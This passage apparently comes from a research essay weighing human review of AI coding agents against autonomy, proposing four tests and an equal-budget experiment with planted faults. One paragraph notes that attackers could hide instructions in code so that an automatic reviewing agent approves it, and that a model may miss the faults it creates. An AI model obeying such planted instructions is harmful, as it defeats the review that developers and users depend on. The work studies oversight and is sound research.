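Monperrus's best reply is that their evidence supports removing people from routine review. If approving hundreds of changes makes people worse at judging them, a firm could reserve its reviewers for the few changes that matter. Adding breaks and deliberate delays would make the review queue even longer.

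Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi could reply that a developer who never reads routine code will be badly prepared for the rare dangerous change. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, and it applies to Monperrus's plan to call people in for the hardest cases. They could also say that Monperrus compares agents with people who have poor tools, too much to read and little reason to be careful.

Automatic reviewers have weaknesses of their own. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the same faults it tends to create, and recommends using several different models. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in code to make a reviewing agent approve it, a problem with no complete solution.

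Both sides would probably agree that quick, routine approval by a tired person is worth little. They disagree about whether a person with good tools, time and training would add enough to an automatic check to justify the cost. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because it tested people only with ordinary permission prompts.

### Four tests

| Question | Result that favours a fixed cost | Result that favours neglect |
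|---|---|---|
| How fast does attention cost fall as design spending rises? | It barely falls, or falls only because people miss more errors | It falls a lot, with no more missed errors |
| How much remains with the best design? | Enough that customers would still pay to avoid it | Too little to affect which product they choose |
| Do the same improvements help autonomous systems? | They save as much human time there, so the gap stays the same | They mainly help advisory tools, so the gap shrinks |
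| Does checking get harder as AI improves? | Checks take longer or catch less | Checks stay as quick and accurate, or improve |

The first test needs several rounds of design work, because one redesign can't show whether the next would help. Suppose 500 hours of work cuts the average review from 20 minutes to 12, and another 500 hours cuts it only to 11.5. Developers would then have neglected the early improvements, but most of the remaining time may be unavoidable, so each explanation could account for part of the original 20 minutes.

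For the second test, researchers could estimate how much a display can help at best by preparing the material by hand. Someone who already knows the right answer would highlight exactly the evidence a reviewer needs, for both correct and incorrect work. If reviewers still take five minutes to decide, better highlighting software won't reduce that time, but a different kind of aid might, such as a formal proof that a computer can check.

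Users will spend some of the remaining time deciding what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer often changed while the agent worked, and expect review to stay important even as models improve. Researchers should also count the time people spend undoing an autonomous agent's wrong guesses about what they want.

The third test matters because a faster check doesn't always make advice more competitive with autonomy. Suppose advice takes 10 minutes of human time per task and autonomy takes 4, mostly to repair mistakes. An aid that lists unmet requirements might cut the time for advice to 7 minutes. But if the autonomous agent can use the same list to correct itself, the time for autonomy might fall to 1 minute, and the gap would still be 6. Software that finds errors well enough to speed up a human reviewer may often be good enough to replace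 one. An aid that helps users work out their own preferences is harder for an agent to use without a person.

For the fourth test, researchers should have people check work by weaker and stronger agents on the same tasks, then repeat the comparison on longer tasks. Otherwise they might attribute difficulty to the agent's strength when it comes from the task's length. Stronger agents may make rarer and subtler mistakes, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite work in which better reasoning made models more likely to invent or misuse tools. But a stronger agent might also write simpler code or explain itself better. Researchers should measure the value of checking separately from its difficulty, since a check may become pointless just because the agent is nearly always right.

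### An experiment with equal budgets

Software maintenance would suit such an experiment, because researchers can plant faults in a private copy of a program and see which ones get through. Professional developers would ask agents to make changes to software they already know. All the agents would use the same model at first, and the design teams would have equal budgets:

| Arm | Who approves each change | Extra design work |
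|---|---|---|
| Current advice | A developer | None |
| Current autonomy | Nobody | None |
| Improved advice | A developer | 2,000 hours on supervision |
| Improved autonomy | Nobody | 2,000 hours on autonomy |
| Autonomy with shared improvements | Nobody | Whatever it can use from the supervision team's work |

The supervision team could spend its hours on displays, checking aids, training and work schedules. The autonomy team could build automatic reviewers, safer permissions and ways to undo mistakes. Each team would get its budget in four instalments, with a short trial after each to measure how quickly the savings shrink. A smaller group would review the material with hand-made highlights, and another trial would repeat the main comparison with a stronger model.

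The main outcome would be total human time per change, including time spent writing the request, recovering from interruptions, reviewing the result and repairing faults later. Researchers would also record how many planted faults reached release and how much damage each would have done. Computing costs and release delays would also matter to customers.

Suppose an AI that gives advice currently takes 30 minutes of human time per change, and an autonomous agent takes 12. After the design work, the improved adviser takes 15 minutes and the improved agent takes 8, with equally few faults. The gap would fall from 18 minutes to 7, which would be strong evidence of neglect. But if the shared improvements cut the autonomous agent's time to 5 minutes, customers could choose that version, and the gap would be 10.

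Planted faults should be about as rare as faults in ordinary work. If 2% of changes contain one, an experiment would need about 7,600 changes per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults caught from 60% to 75%. Forty developers who each handled 15 changes a week would take about 13 weeks to handle enough changes for one arm. The experiment would need more changes than this estimate, because changes handled by the same developer are not independent. Detecting differences in time would require far fewer changes, so the trials after each instalment could be small.

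A trial of that length would also give people time to learn a new interface and then get bored with it. Developers could review some code without AI once a month to test whether their skills were fading.

Equal budgets would not correct for past spending. If companies have already made the easy improvements to autonomy, the supervision team may get more from its 2,000 hours simply because it started later. That result would still show neglect, since it would mean the next dollar should go to supervision. But it would not show that advice could eventually catch up, so the savings from the last instalment matter more than the average.

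Code is also easier to test and reverse than most decisions, so researchers should repeat the experiment on something like prescription renewals. Physicians could review past requests with planted errors, such as a missing blood test, without putting any patient at risk.
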